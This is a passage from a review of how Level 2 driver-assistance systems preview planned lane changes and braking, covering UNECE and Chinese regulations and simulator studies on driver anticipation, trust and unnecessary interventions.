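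Sometimes the car cancels a lane change because a gap closes after the arrow has appeared. When a system suppresses a lane change it has begun to signal, UNECE requires a visual message together with a sound or vibration. Without this notice, the driver might keep expecting the car to move over, or wonder whether the system had failed.

### A notice or a drawn path?

UNECE's rules on driver information require visual information that is unambiguous, timely and not confusing. They don't require a drawn path. A ribbon into the next lane could meet the standard, as could an arrow or a message such as "Changing lanes to the left". A car may announce several linked maneuvers together, provided the driver can understand the combination.

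The difference between a maneuver notice and a drawn path matters most when the car plans to continue in its lane. A car that has failed to detect a stopped truck ahead in its lane won't change lanes or turn, so it has no maneuver to announce under UNECE's definition. A display that shows only required notices would stay blank, but a continuously drawn path would still let the driver compare the car's plan with the road.

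The rules cover braking in less detail than lane changes. UNECE requires that a car's messages help drivers understand the system's "intended control outputs", which would include braking. But this general clause doesn't specify how early or in what form the car must show this information, and braking isn't among the maneuvers the car must announce.

There are more specific rules for two situations in which a car may slow down or the driver may feel a strong force:

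- **Speed limits.** When the detected limit changes, the car must give a sound or vibration, which the driver can switch off permanently. If the new limit is below the car's current maximum speed, that maximum drops automatically. Manufacturers may let the driver confirm or reject the change first, but don't have to.
- **Sharp bends.** A passenger car may exceed a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s² only under certain conditions, one of which is that it gives the driver visual information about the situation. At 100 km/h, a bend with a radius of less than about 257 meters would produce that much acceleration.

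The rule for bends covers an "upcoming or ongoing" situation, so the message can arrive when the car is already in the curve. The rule also leaves out most motorway bends. Drivers in the study by Rittger and colleagues wanted a clear drawing of a curve with an 857-meter radius, but at 130 km/h that curve would produce only about 1.5 m/s² of lateral acceleration, so the rule would not require a display to show it.

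### Maneuvers with hands off the wheel

The 01 series also allows hands-free driving on highways at up to 130 km/h, but UNECE doesn't allow a hands-free car to start maneuvers by itself. The car can still propose a lane change and wait for the driver to confirm it.

A driver needs longer to stop a maneuver when their hands are in their lap. For hands-free driving, UNECE tells the manufacturer to assume that a driver needs at least one second to respond to an alert and take hold of the steering wheel, unless the manufacturer can show that other measures keep the car controllable. A car at 130 km/h travels 36 meters in that second. Drivers also have less time to read a screen at that speed, because the car must tell them to look back at the road after at most 3.5 seconds, compared with five seconds at lower speeds.

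A further revision, the 02 series, would lift both restrictions. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes a proposal to allow system-initiated maneuvers off the highway and during hands-free driving, and to strengthen driver monitoring. Norway's representative welcomed the better monitoring but warned that the other changes could bring these systems too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The task force chair replied that each revision added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems.

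The chair's reply does not address whether drivers will notice a preview, understand it and react in time. A revision with no known defects can still rely on them to do so, and showing that they will requires evidence from drivers. In May 2026, with a vote on the proposal due in June, the task force was itself asking for feedback on how the existing rules had worked in practice, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026).

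### China's mandatory standard

China will enforce its own rules for "combined driver assistance", the Chinese term for Level 2 systems, from January 1, 2027. The industry ministry announced them on July 2, 2026, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). MarkLines' *China officially releases mandatory national standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) gives the standard's number as GB 47955—2026.

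China's mandatory standard covers driver assistance systems that stay in one lane, those that can change lanes, and those that follow a navigation route. It includes requirements for driver-car interaction, user instructions and training, according to Hunan Today's *China Issues Mandatory Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems*. Training could teach drivers what a blue line or an arrow on the screen means.

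UNECE's wording is not a reliable guide to what a car in China must announce. SESEC's *Call for Comments on National Mandatory Standard for Combined Driver Assistance System*, a notice from an office that represents European standards bodies in China, compares an earlier draft of the Chinese standard with the international rules. The draft drew on UN Regulation No. 171 but departed from it on several points, including how the car notifies the user. It also excluded parking assistance. If the final standard keeps that exclusion, it won't cover whether a car must show the parking space it has chosen, as Tesla's does.

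Code of China's *GB/T 44461.2-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024) is an earlier Chinese standard, and only a recommendation. Under it, a system may not start a lane change while it is prompting the driver to put their hands back on the wheel, and it may not cross two or more lanes in one procedure. A preview can therefore show the whole maneuver with a single arrow into the next lane. Under UNECE's rules, a car that crosses three lanes to reach an exit could announce the moves together, and its driver would have to check three lanes of traffic after one message.

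## Do previews help drivers know what the car will do next?

Regulators can require a car to show an arrow before it changes lanes, but the arrow is useful only if it helps the driver understand what the car will do. Few experiments have directly tested whether it does. In the closest test on a head-down display, words and pictures alone improved drivers' awareness of what the car was doing in only one of four maneuvers, but adding a sound helped much more.

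### How to measure anticipation

Suppose a car is about to pull out and pass a truck. An experimenter can check in several ways whether the driver anticipates this:

- **Naming the maneuver.** The experimenter pauses the simulation and asks what the car will do next. A correct answer shows that the driver knows, although the question itself may have made them think about it.
- **Looking in the right place early.** An eye tracker records whether the driver checks the left mirror before the car moves over. Some drivers will do so out of habit.
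- **Preparing to act.** A camera records a foot moving toward the brake or a hand moving toward the wheel. This measure misses drivers who expect the lane change and are happy with it.

Questionnaires about awareness usually measure how well informed drivers feel. In a typical item, drivers rate how much information they have gained about the situation. They can give a high rating without being able to name the car's next maneuver.

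Drivers also have to anticipate both what traffic will do and what their own car will do. A preview shows only what the car will do, but most of the behavioral evidence is about anticipating traffic.

### Naming the car's next action

Kim, van Egmond and Happee (2024), in *How manoeuvre information via auditory (spatial and beep) and visual UI*, came closest to testing a head-down preview. In a Delft simulator, 27 drivers rode in a Level 3 car while typing on a tablet in their laps. The car overtook a slower vehicle, braked for a traffic jam, left the highway and drove through a roundabout.

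Each driver tried four displays. In the simplest, a 10.1-inch screen on the center console showed only the automation mode. The second added the current maneuver in words and pictures. The other two also played a sound just before each maneuver. One used the same beep every time, and the other used a sound that moved around the cabin to match the car's movement.

After each maneuver, the researchers asked drivers about the situation and gave them a third of a point each for perceiving it, understanding it and being able to predict the car's action. Overtaking was the only maneuver for which drivers scored significantly higher with the silent pictures than with the mode icon. With either sound, they scored higher than with the icon for all four maneuvers, and higher than with the silent pictures for all except the roundabout.

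The beep was the same for every maneuver, so drivers could not tell from it what the car was about to do. It probably helped by making them look up at the right moment, since they did not look at the screen significantly more overall. Across the four displays, drivers looked at the screen about 4 percent of the time, or roughly 17 seconds in a seven-minute drive, so someone busy typing could easily miss a silent picture. The beep annoyed only one participant, while 15 complained that the moving sounds were too long or unclear.

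Drivers looked at the road only about 5 percent of the time. A Level 3 driver is allowed to do this, and it caused no trouble here because every plan was correct. But a driver could have gotten a perfect score by reading the screen, without knowing whether it was safe to pull out. A Level 2 driver has to know both what the car will do next and whether it is safe.

The scores also measure prediction only loosely. Two thirds of each score came from perceiving and understanding the situation. Drivers answered the questions after the maneuver, so they could have answered correctly without knowing about it beforehand. The maneuvers were also in the same order on all four drives, so by the last drive a driver could have expected the roundabout without any display. The researchers varied the order of the displays, so this shouldn't have favored any of them, but it may have made the differences between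 them look smaller.

### Noticing and reading the cluster

A driver who looks at the instrument cluster still has to interpret it correctly. Feierle, Beller and Bengler (2019), in *Head-Up Displays in Urban Partially Automated Driving*, argue that a supervising driver needs to be aware of the system's planned actions as well as its current ones. In *Evaluation of Display Concepts for the Instrument Cluster in Urban Automated Driving*, Feierle, Bücherl and colleagues (2020) tested two cluster layouts with 30 people, a conventional one and one that changed what it showed, and where, according to the car's level of automation.

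Participants did an occlusion task, in which their view of the display was repeatedly blocked to imitate a driver who keeps looking back at the road. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between the layouts. They also did a choice reaction task, in which they had to select the right response to what they saw as fast as they could. They were faster with the adaptive layout but made more mistakes. They still preferred the adaptive layout.

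Trading accuracy for speed would be a poor choice for a preview, since a driver who misreads an arrow will check the wrong mirror. But these tasks tested how well people read a cluster, and reading it well is only the first step toward predicting what the car will do next.

Drivers may also fail to notice that the cluster has changed. In a simulator study by van den Beukel, van der Voort and Eger (2016), in *Supporting the changing driver's task*, 37 people supervised a traffic-jam assistant that drove at up to 50 km/h. A tablet with news and music was within reach. The participants tried three sets of signals, none of which included a planned path:

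- **Sounds only.** One sound asked for attention and a harsher one told the driver to take over.
- **Sounds and icons.** A display behind the steering wheel also showed the system's status and warnings.
- **Sounds and lights.** Strips along the edges of the windshield and side windows lit up where attention was needed. In urgent cases they turned red and the seat vibrated.

Where two highways merged, the icons and lights gave a silent warning. Participants noticed the lights in 19 of 23 cases (83 percent) but the icons in only 9 of 22 (41 percent). One likely reason is that the steering wheel blocked the view of the icons, which 13 participants reported. It could also block a preview shown in the same place.

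Participants sometimes also noticed a hazard without realizing they might have to act on it. The researchers paused the simulation and asked what was nearby, what it meant and what might make the driver take over. When a vehicle passed on the right, at least 90 percent of participants saw it and understood that it might cut in. Only 50 to 58 percent foresaw that they might have to take over, with little difference between the displays.

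Another scenario shows why drivers' sense of being informed is a poor measure of their understanding. Traffic was moving at around 50 km/h, the speed above which the assistant would switch off. Participants felt best informed with the icons, rating the information 5.06 out of 7, compared with 4.42 with the lights. But only 16 percent understood the situation with the icons, compared with 39 percent with the lights. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the reversal may be chance, but a designer with only the ratings would have chosen the icons.

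The lights did not help drivers avoid crashes. Participants crashed in 10 of 49 emergencies with the lights, 7 of 48 with sounds only and 6 of 47 with the icons, and these differences may also be due to chance. Van den Beukel and colleagues suspect that the combination of red light, sound and vibration annoyed or startled people. They conclude that supervising and intervening benefit from different features. Their results show that a display can improve supervision without improving intervention, but not what would help in an emergency. A designer could reasonably keep an early, calm preview separate from the braking alarm.

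### Acting before the brake lights come on

In *In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles*, He, Kanaan and Donmez judged anticipation by drivers' actions. In a Toronto simulator, 24 novice and 24 experienced drivers supervised a Level 2 car. A small bonus encouraged them to also do a word-matching task on a touchscreen beside the dashboard.

Each driver used one of three displays, all on the windshield. The basic display showed only whether the automation was on. The takeover display added bars on the road that showed how hard the vehicle ahead could brake before the automation could no longer cope. If that vehicle braked harder than this limit, the bars turned red, a brake icon appeared and the car beeped. The traffic display had all of this plus a small diagram in the lower right corner of the windshield, which showed the vehicles in a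 developing conflict and where they might go. None of the displays showed the planned path of the driver's own car.

The drivers faced eight situations that they could anticipate. In one, they followed a line of four vehicles along a rural road toward a slow tractor. The vehicle at the front braked, then the next, and so on down the line. The cues were the tractor, the shrinking gaps and the distant brake lights. The event began when the vehicle directly ahead braked, on average 37 seconds after the first cue appeared. In the other types of situation, drivers had 10 to 13 seconds between the first cue and the event.

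He and colleagues counted two kinds of anticipation. A pre-event action was a change the driver made before the event began, such as braking or lowering the set speed. Pre-event preparation was a visible sign of readiness, such as moving a foot toward the brake. Three raters judged the videos, and the researchers discarded cases where the driver had not looked at any cue on the road.

Drivers anticipated events most often with the traffic display and least often with the takeover display. The odds of anticipation with the traffic display were 2.6 times as high as with the basic display and 9.8 times as high as with the takeover display. Odds are the number of times something happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. If drivers had anticipated 10 events in 100 with the takeover display, odds 9.8 times as high would mean about 52 in 100 with the traffic display, or about five times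 as many. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 27 to 76 in 100.

No driver with the takeover display acted early in any of the 128 situations this group faced. Some prepared to act but then waited for the alarm. The traffic display did not produce significantly more early actions than the basic display either, so its advantage seems to have come mainly from drivers preparing to act.

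The eye-tracking data may explain why the takeover display did worst. Drivers who used it were slower to look at the first cue and spent less time looking at cues than either of the other groups. The other groups looked at the word task less once cues appeared, but the takeover group showed no significant drop.

When drivers had to act to avoid a crash, those with the takeover display still kept a longer minimum gap to the vehicle ahead than those with the basic display, though the traffic display group kept the longest. An alarm can therefore improve a driver's last-second response while making them less likely to anticipate the problem. When the automation could handle the situation by itself, the takeover group had shorter gaps than both other groups.

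The drivers found the car more satisfying with the takeover display than with the traffic display, even though they anticipated far less with it.

### Watching the display instead of the road

The alarms in the Toronto study never failed, so waiting for one was a fairly reasonable strategy. Waiting would be dangerous in a real Level 2 car, because the system can fail without triggering an alarm. He and colleagues interpret the waiting as overreliance and suggest that the traffic diagram prevented it by helping drivers understand what was happening around them.

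The diagram had advantages that a production display would lack. The simulator's software supplied the exact position of every vehicle, and the diagram left out any that didn't matter to the conflict. A real car would have to identify the tractor as relevant, and might need data from other vehicles or the road to do it. The drivers also never saw a diagram that omitted a relevant vehicle.

Drivers with the traffic display prepared more often than drivers with the basic display, though they did not look at the cues on the road significantly more. They had all looked at a cue at least once before the researchers counted them as prepared, so they weren't relying on the diagram alone. The diagram probably helped them understand what they saw. These results don't show whether drivers would have noticed a tractor that was missing from the diagram, which matters more for silent failures.

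A planned path could affect drivers in either way. Like the takeover display, it shows what the automation is doing and leaves out most of the traffic. In the tractor scenario, a planner that responds only to the vehicle directly ahead would not slow down until that vehicle braked, so the preview would show a steady path for most of the 37 seconds. A driver who watched it instead of the road would learn about the tractor late.

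The same kind of preview could help in a lane change. An arrow to the left gives the driver a reason to check the left mirror, much as the lights in the study by van den Beukel and colleagues drew attention to one side of the car. This helps only if the driver looks up from the arrow. Researchers could test this directly by adding a planned path to the Toronto displays and recording whether drivers then looked at the cues earlier or later.

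### How much of the evidence is behavior?

The glances and foot movements recorded in Toronto are the strongest behavioral evidence, but the displays tested there did not show a planned path. Kim and colleagues told drivers about the car's maneuvers, and their main evidence of better awareness came from drivers' answers to questions. Gaze recordings, usable for 18 of the 27 drivers, showed no significant change.

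The evidence on how a planned path drawn on the road affects drivers' awareness comes from self-reports. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) divided 48 drivers in a simulator into four groups. An augmented-reality head-up display showed one group the objects the car had detected, another the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, and a third both. The fourth group saw neither. After each of six silent failures, the drivers rated their own awareness of the situation.

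Drivers who saw only the detected objects rated their awareness 0.61 points higher, on a scale up to 7, than those who saw neither the objects nor the planned path. They also rated it higher than drivers who saw both, which suggests that the combined display may have been too cluttered. The planned path alone made no significant difference in these direct comparisons, but a second analysis of the same data, which modeled how the displays might affect performance through awareness, did show a gain from the path. With only 12 drivers in each group and conflicting results, it's unclear whether the path helped.

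Wang and colleagues caution that such ratings can depend on what drivers remember and on how the event turned out. A driver who has just avoided a pedestrian may well feel they were aware of the danger all along.

All the experiments that tested anticipation took place in simulators. The German study of curve displays used real roads but did not test whether people could predict what the car would do. A simple road test could use a dual-control car with the preview covered on some trips. Shortly before each lane change, researchers would ask the person in the driver's seat what the car will do next.

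## Do previews make drivers feel safer, more comfortable or more trusting?

A preview can make drivers feel safer without helping them predict what the car will do, so researchers measure the two separately. Whether drivers feel safer seems to depend on how the car delivers the message. In the most relevant test on a center screen, drivers trusted the car most when it announced its maneuvers aloud as well as on the screen, while silent maneuver messages made no significant difference to trust. The extra trust did not change how often drivers braked.

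### Merging traffic in a simulator

*Designing user interfaces for partially automated Vehicles* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 drivers in a simulator in Delft. These drivers supervised a Level 2 car with their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, unlike the Delft drivers who typed on a tablet in a Level 3 car. They could brake whenever they felt they should, but the researchers had disabled takeovers by steering.

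The car drove along a highway at 100 km/h, and on each drive other cars merged in front of it eight times, leaving a gap of either 25 meters or 5 meters. At that speed, a car covers 5 meters in less than a fifth of a second. The drivers' car responded by changing lanes or by braking, either gently at 2 m/s² or very hard at 8 m/s². It avoided a collision every time.

Each driver did one drive without a display and four with a 10.1-inch tablet on the center console. The tablet showed the car and nearby traffic from above, from 10 meters behind the car to 60 meters ahead. A message popped up when the car detected a merging vehicle. On two of the drives, a maneuver message with text and an icon then appeared in the same place, just before the car slowed or changed lanes. Two of the display versions also played a chime and a recorded voice.

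| On the screen | Spoken | Drivers' overall ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic, detection message and maneuver message | "Merging vehicle detected", then "We are slowing down" or "We are changing lane" | 1 |
| Traffic and detection message | "Merging vehicle detected" | 2 |
| Traffic, detection message and maneuver message | Nothing | 3 |
| Traffic and detection message | Nothing | 4 |
| No display | Nothing | 5 |

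The ranking covers how well the car communicated, how useful the display was and how easy it was to use. Drivers disagreed mainly about second and third place.

The messages began four seconds before the other car started to merge. The researchers chose this timing after showing videos to 24 people. Fifteen trusted the car more with the early message, and one trusted it more with a later one. The chime and both spoken messages last about 3.6 seconds together, so they take up nearly all of that time. The timing assumes the car can recognize an upcoming merge from a turn signal or a radio message, so a real car would have less notice when another driver merges without signaling.

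### Trust rose with spoken maneuver messages

After each merge, drivers rated their trust in the automation and the risk they had felt on ten-point scales. Trust was highest with the full display, which gave the maneuver message aloud and on the screen. It was significantly higher than with either display that reported only the merging vehicle. One of those two also used the voice, so the difference came from the maneuver messages rather than from sound in general.

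The same maneuver messages did not raise trust significantly when they appeared silently on the screen. Kim and colleagues suggest that drivers looked at the screen when the merging car appeared on it, looked back at the road, and missed the message that followed. A silent preview on a center screen may therefore fail because drivers are watching the road, as they should when supervising the car.

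The statistics leave some doubt about the size of the benefit. To correct for multiple comparisons, the researchers set a significance threshold of 0.005 for differences between pairs of displays, but the two p-values for trust are 0.025 and 0.029, which pass only if the software had already adjusted them. The paper also lists no significant difference in trust between the full display and no display. Perceived risk was lowest with the full display, but the overall effect of the displays on perceived risk just missed significance (p = 0.050).

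Nineteen of the 22 drivers wanted to hear maneuver messages, including nine who wanted sound alone. The other three preferred the screen alone. These preferences might change after a month of commuting, since Kim and colleagues warn that frequent spoken messages could become annoying.

### Traffic mattered more than the display

The size of the gap and the car's response affected trust far more than the display did. Kim and colleagues report effect sizes on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher number means a factor explains more of the relevant variation in the ratings. For trust, the effect size was 0.20 for the display, 0.72 for the car's response and 0.81 for the gap. For perceived risk, it was 0.11 for the display and 0.90 for the gap.

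Drivers felt least safe when a car merged 5 meters ahead and their own car braked hard. No display made them feel entirely safe in that situation. Making the car respond earlier and more gently would probably improve drivers' comfort more than redesigning the screen.

The car handled every merge, so high trust was reasonable within the experiment. Because the researchers staged no failures, they could not check whether trust would fall if the car performed badly.

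### Braking stayed the same

Drivers did not brake less with the full display, which suggests that it did not reassure them enough to change their behavior. The number of drivers who braked was almost the same in all five conditions. Eight drivers braked at least once in every condition, including the one without a display, eight never braked, and the other six braked on some drives but not others.

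Still, the eight participants who braked on every drive trusted the car less and felt more at risk than the eight who never braked. These differences between people were apparently too large for a display to offset.

Drivers braked only when a car merged 5 meters ahead and the automation braked at 8 m/s², close to an emergency stop. Braking then may be a reflex that no message can prevent. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of whether a preview would stop drivers from braking in ordinary traffic, where they have time to think.

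Drivers looked at the center console more often with any of the displays than without one, and with three of the four they looked at the road significantly less. Adding a voice did not significantly reduce the time they spent looking at the screen. Some people looked at the screen far more than others, whichever version they had, but those who looked more did not trust the car more. Looking away from the road is a real drawback for a Level 2 driver, but here it did not measurably change braking.

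### One display or five

In the same team's preliminary experiment, each person used only one of the five conditions. All four displays performed significantly better than no display, but they did not differ significantly from one another. Spoken maneuver messages showed an advantage only when the same drivers tried every version.

Differences between people may have hidden a real advantage in the preliminary experiment. A trusting person with a plain display may give a higher score than a wary person with the best one. Comparing each driver's ratings across displays removes this problem.

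It's also possible that drivers notice what a display lacks only after trying a better one. Someone who has heard "We are slowing down" on one drive may rate a silent display lower on the next. Kim and colleagues found no significant effect of the order in which drivers tried the displays, so this is unlikely to explain the whole result. But most people use one car with one display, so their experience is closer to that of drivers in the preliminary experiment. Spoken messages could impress people on a test drive but make less difference to owners.

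In the preliminary experiment, people braked most without a display and least with the full one, but the main experiment did not reproduce this pattern. The researchers suspect that individual differences may have distorted the earlier result.

### When people have time to watch the screen

Ma, Morris and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating what level of visual information inspires trust in a user*, found higher trust with silent pictures alone. Thirty people sat in the driver's seat of a stationary Nissan van and watched ten videos of real roads, each about two minutes long. They imagined that they were in a highly automated car, which they did not have to supervise. The researchers divided them into three groups of ten:

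- **No information.** This group saw only the road.
- **Signs and surroundings.** A tablet in place of the instrument panel showed traffic signs and what the car could see, such as a parked vehicle.
- **Signs, surroundings and maneuvers.** The tablet also showed what the car would do, such as move into the left lane.

Participants answered 20 questions after each video, for a maximum score of 140. The average was about 91 without information and 92 when the tablet showed signs and surroundings, but rose to 105 when it also showed maneuvers.

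The results probably differ from Delft's largely because of what participants were doing. Ma and colleagues told participants to pay attention to the tablet and gave them no traffic to supervise or pedals to use, so participants were unlikely to miss a picture. Their result may therefore apply to someone relaxing in a Level 4 car, but not to a Level 2 driver.

The reported p-value of about 0.00001 also overstates the strength of the evidence, because it comes from comparing the groups' total scores for each of the ten videos rather than the scores of individual people. Each group's ten totals came from the same ten people, so a few naturally trusting members would have raised all of them. In addition, eight of the 20 questions concerned the information itself or people's willingness to use such a car, so some of the 13-point gain may reflect satisfaction with the display rather than trust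 in the car.

Trust also rose in the group that saw no display, from an average score of about 86 after the first video to 95 after the last. Everyone watched the videos in the same order, so trust may have risen because the later roads were more reassuring. But the size of the rise suggests that twenty minutes of uneventful riding could raise trust nearly as much as the maneuver pictures did.

### Reasons and maneuvers

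Ma and colleagues describe an experiment by Koo and colleagues in which a car said aloud what it would do, why it would do it, or both. People trusted the car more when they heard only the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", than when they heard only the action, such as "Car is braking", or both.

This seems to contradict the Delft result, where adding the action to the reason raised trust. The two experiments differed in timing, traffic and wording, so it's hard to tell why their results differ. Drivers in the Delft experiment also never heard the action without the reason, so we can't tell from it how well "We are slowing down" works alone.

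According to Colley and colleagues, people in Koo's experiment drove most safely when they heard both messages. They trusted a different option most, so a designer who chose by trust would not have picked the one with which people drove best.

Ayoub and Zhou's *Investigating drivers' trust in autonomous vehicles' decisions of lane changing events* looked at how many reasons to give for a lane change. Their online survey at the University of Michigan-Dearborn used lane changes that software had predicted from real highway traffic. Participants saw between three and seven facts about each lane change, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead or the speed of a vehicle behind. Half of the questions showed these facts in still pictures and half in tables. The researchers analyzed 190 of 250 responses after removing people who had answered too quickly.

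With pictures, the lane changes looked riskier as the number of facts increased. Average perceived risk for the same lane changes was 3.68 out of 7 with three facts and 5.00 with seven. Trust did not rise or fall steadily. It was 4.74 with three facts, 3.97 with five and 4.72 with six.

One plausible reason for the higher risk ratings is that each fact drew attention to another vehicle that could cause trouble. This may help a supervising driver, even if it is less comforting. Participants tended to prefer four to six facts, but they could study each picture for as long as they wanted. A driver may have only three seconds before a lane change, so the preferred number is a poor guide for a preview.

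### Lower trust after seeing the plan

In the experiment with the recorded ride through Ulm, described earlier, viewers trusted the car less when a simulated windshield showed its planned path. Colley and colleagues divided the viewers into eight groups, which saw every combination of three kinds of graphics:

- **Detection.** Colors marked the pedestrians, vehicles and signs that the software had found.
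- **Prediction.** Symbols and arrows showed where other people and vehicles were likely to go.
- **Planning.** A series of arrows showed the car's own planned path.

Showing the planned path did not significantly improve people's sense of what the car would do next. It also lowered their opinion of how well the car recognized signs and predicted other people's movements, even though the ride was identical. The path made the reasons for the car's behavior clearer when the display also showed detected objects, but less clear when it didn't. A planned path may confuse people if they can't see what the car is responding to.

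Predictions caused more problems, raising mental workload from 9.89 to 12.40 on a 20-point scale and perceived clutter from 2.53 to 4.16 out of 7. People who saw them also rated the car's steering slightly worse, although the steering was identical.

Colley and colleagues think the results show that people who saw no graphics overtrusted a system they didn't understand, and that the graphics made people more realistic by revealing errors and uncertainty. This is possible, but the researchers had drawn the planned path by hand and colored it from blue to pink to show decreasing certainty. Viewers may have reacted to the suggestion of doubt rather than to the plan.

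However, in the later experiment with almost seven minutes of real driving, people trusted the car more when they saw its planned path. Kim and colleagues also cite *The influence of system transparency on trust*, by Oliveira, Burns and colleagues, as evidence that showing the route in augmented reality can increase trust. Because the results conflict, a designer can't assume that drawing the path will increase or decrease trust in a car.

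### Less stress without more trust

People can find a ride less stressful without thinking better of the car. In *Shared intention and shared awareness for conditional automated driving* (2024), Swain and colleagues asked 394 people in Australia to monitor an automated car in six video clips of 10 to 15 seconds each. Some saw no display, some saw a forecast of the car's path, and some saw the forecast plus transparent blue boxes around road users who might contribute to a crash.

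The path was associated with lower stress, higher perceived usefulness and greater willingness to use automated cars. The researchers also measured trust but do not list it among the benefits. Knowing that the car is about to turn can spare drivers an unpleasant surprise even if they still doubt that it will turn safely.

That combination might be ideal for a supervising driver, because someone who is calm but skeptical has reason to keep watching the road. We can't tell from this study whether drivers would do so, because the clips were very short and the participants had no car to control. The boxes around road users also suggest graphics laid over the road rather than drawn on the instrument cluster. A photo experiment by Swain and colleagues, covered later, tested whether people notice a wrong path.

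### Preferences after three days

Most experiments last an hour or two, so they capture first impressions. Colley and colleagues (2026) followed 74 people in the United States over three days as they watched rides in a virtual Tesla with a simulated augmented-reality windshield. The display could show the planned path, detected objects, predictions and other information, with adjustable size and transparency.

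On the first day, some people used a standard design made by eight experts and others designed their own. For the rest, software suggested a design, asked for ratings after a 33-second ride, and used the answers to suggest a better one. The researchers then froze some of the designs at random and let the software keep adjusting the others once a day.

When the display continued to be adjusted, average trust rose from 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 over the three days, and mental workload fell from 7.3 to 4.4 out of 20. When the design was frozen, people found the display less useful and less attractive as the days passed. A favorable rating on the first day may therefore poorly predict how owners will feel later.

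The experiment can't isolate the effect of showing the planned path, because the path was only one of the elements the software could switch on or off. Each combination of starting design and later treatment also had fewer than seven people on average. Participants whose designs kept changing felt more in control of the process, which may itself have improved their ratings.

A more serious problem with using this method in a real car is that the software searched for designs people trusted without any information about how trustworthy the car was. It could just as easily find a reassuring display for a car that misses stopped trucks. The method would be safer if the software also counted how often drivers caught the car's mistakes.

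### Passengers and drivers in real cars

A real car adds forces and risks that a video lacks. *Assessing Alternate Approaches for Conveying Automated Vehicle "Intentions"* (Basantis, 2019) tested 37 people as passengers on a closed track in Virginia. They sat in the back of a converted Cadillac with nobody in the driver's seat. A researcher in the front passenger seat had a hidden brake and pretended to be another participant.

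One group of passengers saw the planned path, pedestrians and roadworks on screens on the backs of the front seats. Another group heard tones when the car started, stopped, changed speed or detected a hazard. A third group had both, and the rest had neither. A 2021 article by Basantis and colleagues compares the same four conditions. According to Kim and colleagues' summary of that article, passengers trusted the car more and felt safer with sounds than with the visual display alone.

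This agrees with the preference for sound in Delft, although the passengers heard tones rather than words. They also didn't have to watch the road, so they could look at the screen as much as they liked. Sound may therefore have advantages beyond reaching a driver who is looking elsewhere. A passenger can hear that the car is about to brake while looking out of the window or talking.

An accidental finding suggests that a short explanation before the ride can reassure passengers too. The researchers told the first group that rode without a display that the car would not follow the lane lines exactly, that its steering wheel made a noise, and that the track was closed to the public. This group's ratings were so high that the researchers worried they would not be able to detect any benefit from a display, so they recruited a second group and did not give it this information. The second group's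 ratings were lower, but the groups had only seven and eight members.

Evidence from drivers on real roads is more limited. Kim and colleagues describe an observational study by Wilson and colleagues in which drivers using Level 2 automation felt reassured when the display showed that the car had detected other vehicles, and kept using the automation. That display showed the car's surroundings rather than its next maneuver. The study also found that uncertainty about how the car would behave was an obstacle to trust, and a preview might reduce that uncertainty.

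In the 2026 paper, Colley and colleagues also cite two studies of highly automated driving in real vehicles, one by Flohr and colleagues and one by Gwangbin Kim and colleagues, as support for showing detected objects and the planned path to keep trust at an appropriate level. This summary needs some caution because, in the same passage, they write that the Ulm experiment found higher trust with the planned path, while the original paper reports lower trust. Studies of highly automated cars also provide little evidence about Level 2 drivers.

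### Motion sickness

Feeling safe is different from being physically comfortable. A preview might reduce motion sickness, because people who know the car is about to brake or turn can brace for it. But a head-down display could also make motion sickness worse, because people have to look down at it while the car moves, as they do when reading a book. A spoken message would give the same warning without making them look down.

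The experiments on trust can't show whether previews reduce motion sickness. None of the 22 drivers in Delft reported any, with or without a display, so there was none for a preview to reduce. Ma and colleagues used a stationary van. Basantis used a car that braked and turned, but accepted only people who were not prone to motion sickness.

A better trial would recruit people who get carsick and take them around the same test track several times, with a silent preview on the instrument cluster on some trips, a spoken preview on others, and none on the rest. The car would brake and turn at irregular intervals so that they couldn't learn the timing. The researchers would also need to record where people looked, because a silent preview can't help someone who doesn't see it.

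## Do previews change when drivers step in on a car that is driving correctly?

A preview can probably prevent some needless braking and steering by drivers, but there is little direct evidence. In one desktop simulator, people intervened less when they could see where the car was about to go. In other experiments, many drivers knew what the car was planning and took over anyway because they disagreed with the plan. How often drivers take over also depends on whether the car waits for their approval or goes ahead unless they object.

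### When is an intervention unnecessary?

An intervention is unnecessary if the driver brakes, steers or switches off the automation even though the car's plan was sound. Suppose the car is about to pass a truck and has correctly measured a safe gap in the left lane. The driver glances in the mirror, thinks the car behind in that lane is closer than it is, and brakes. Traffic behind has to brake too, and the driver has to restart the automation or carry on manually. According to Hu et al. (2025), low trust often leads to excessive takeovers, which make automated driving less efficient and may add risk.

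The driver can't know at the time how the maneuver would have ended, so an unnecessary intervention can still be a sensible one.

Reducing interventions is good only if drivers still step in when they need to. Suppose a car announces 1,000 lane changes, 10 of them unsafe. With one display, drivers stop 200 safe lane changes and 9 unsafe ones. With another, they stop 50 safe ones and 5 unsafe ones. The ride is much smoother with the second display, but five unsafe lane changes go ahead instead of one.

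### One overtake in five

In *What Makes Conditional Automation Drivers Decide to Intervene?*, Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024) counted unnecessary interventions in a simulator at the Japan Automobile Research Institute. All 23 participants were researchers at the institute. Each participant's Level 3 car came up behind a stopped vehicle 12 times on a two-lane residential street. The car passed in the oncoming lane without stopping if that lane was clear for long enough, and otherwise stopped and waited. A dashboard screen showed the system's status and the surrounding traffic.

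The car could handle all 12 situations, but the researchers didn't tell participants this. Participants interrupted 57 of the 276 overtakes, about one in five. In another 108 cases they wanted to step in but didn't.

Participants intervened in 34 of 92 overtakes when an oncoming vehicle was far away, in 15 of 92 when oncoming vehicles were passing close together, and in 8 of 92 when there were none. When the oncoming vehicle was far away, the gap was about 266 meters, which the car treated as too short, so it stopped to wait. Some participants doubted that it had detected the distant vehicle. About half of the interventions came while the car was still approaching the stopped vehicle.

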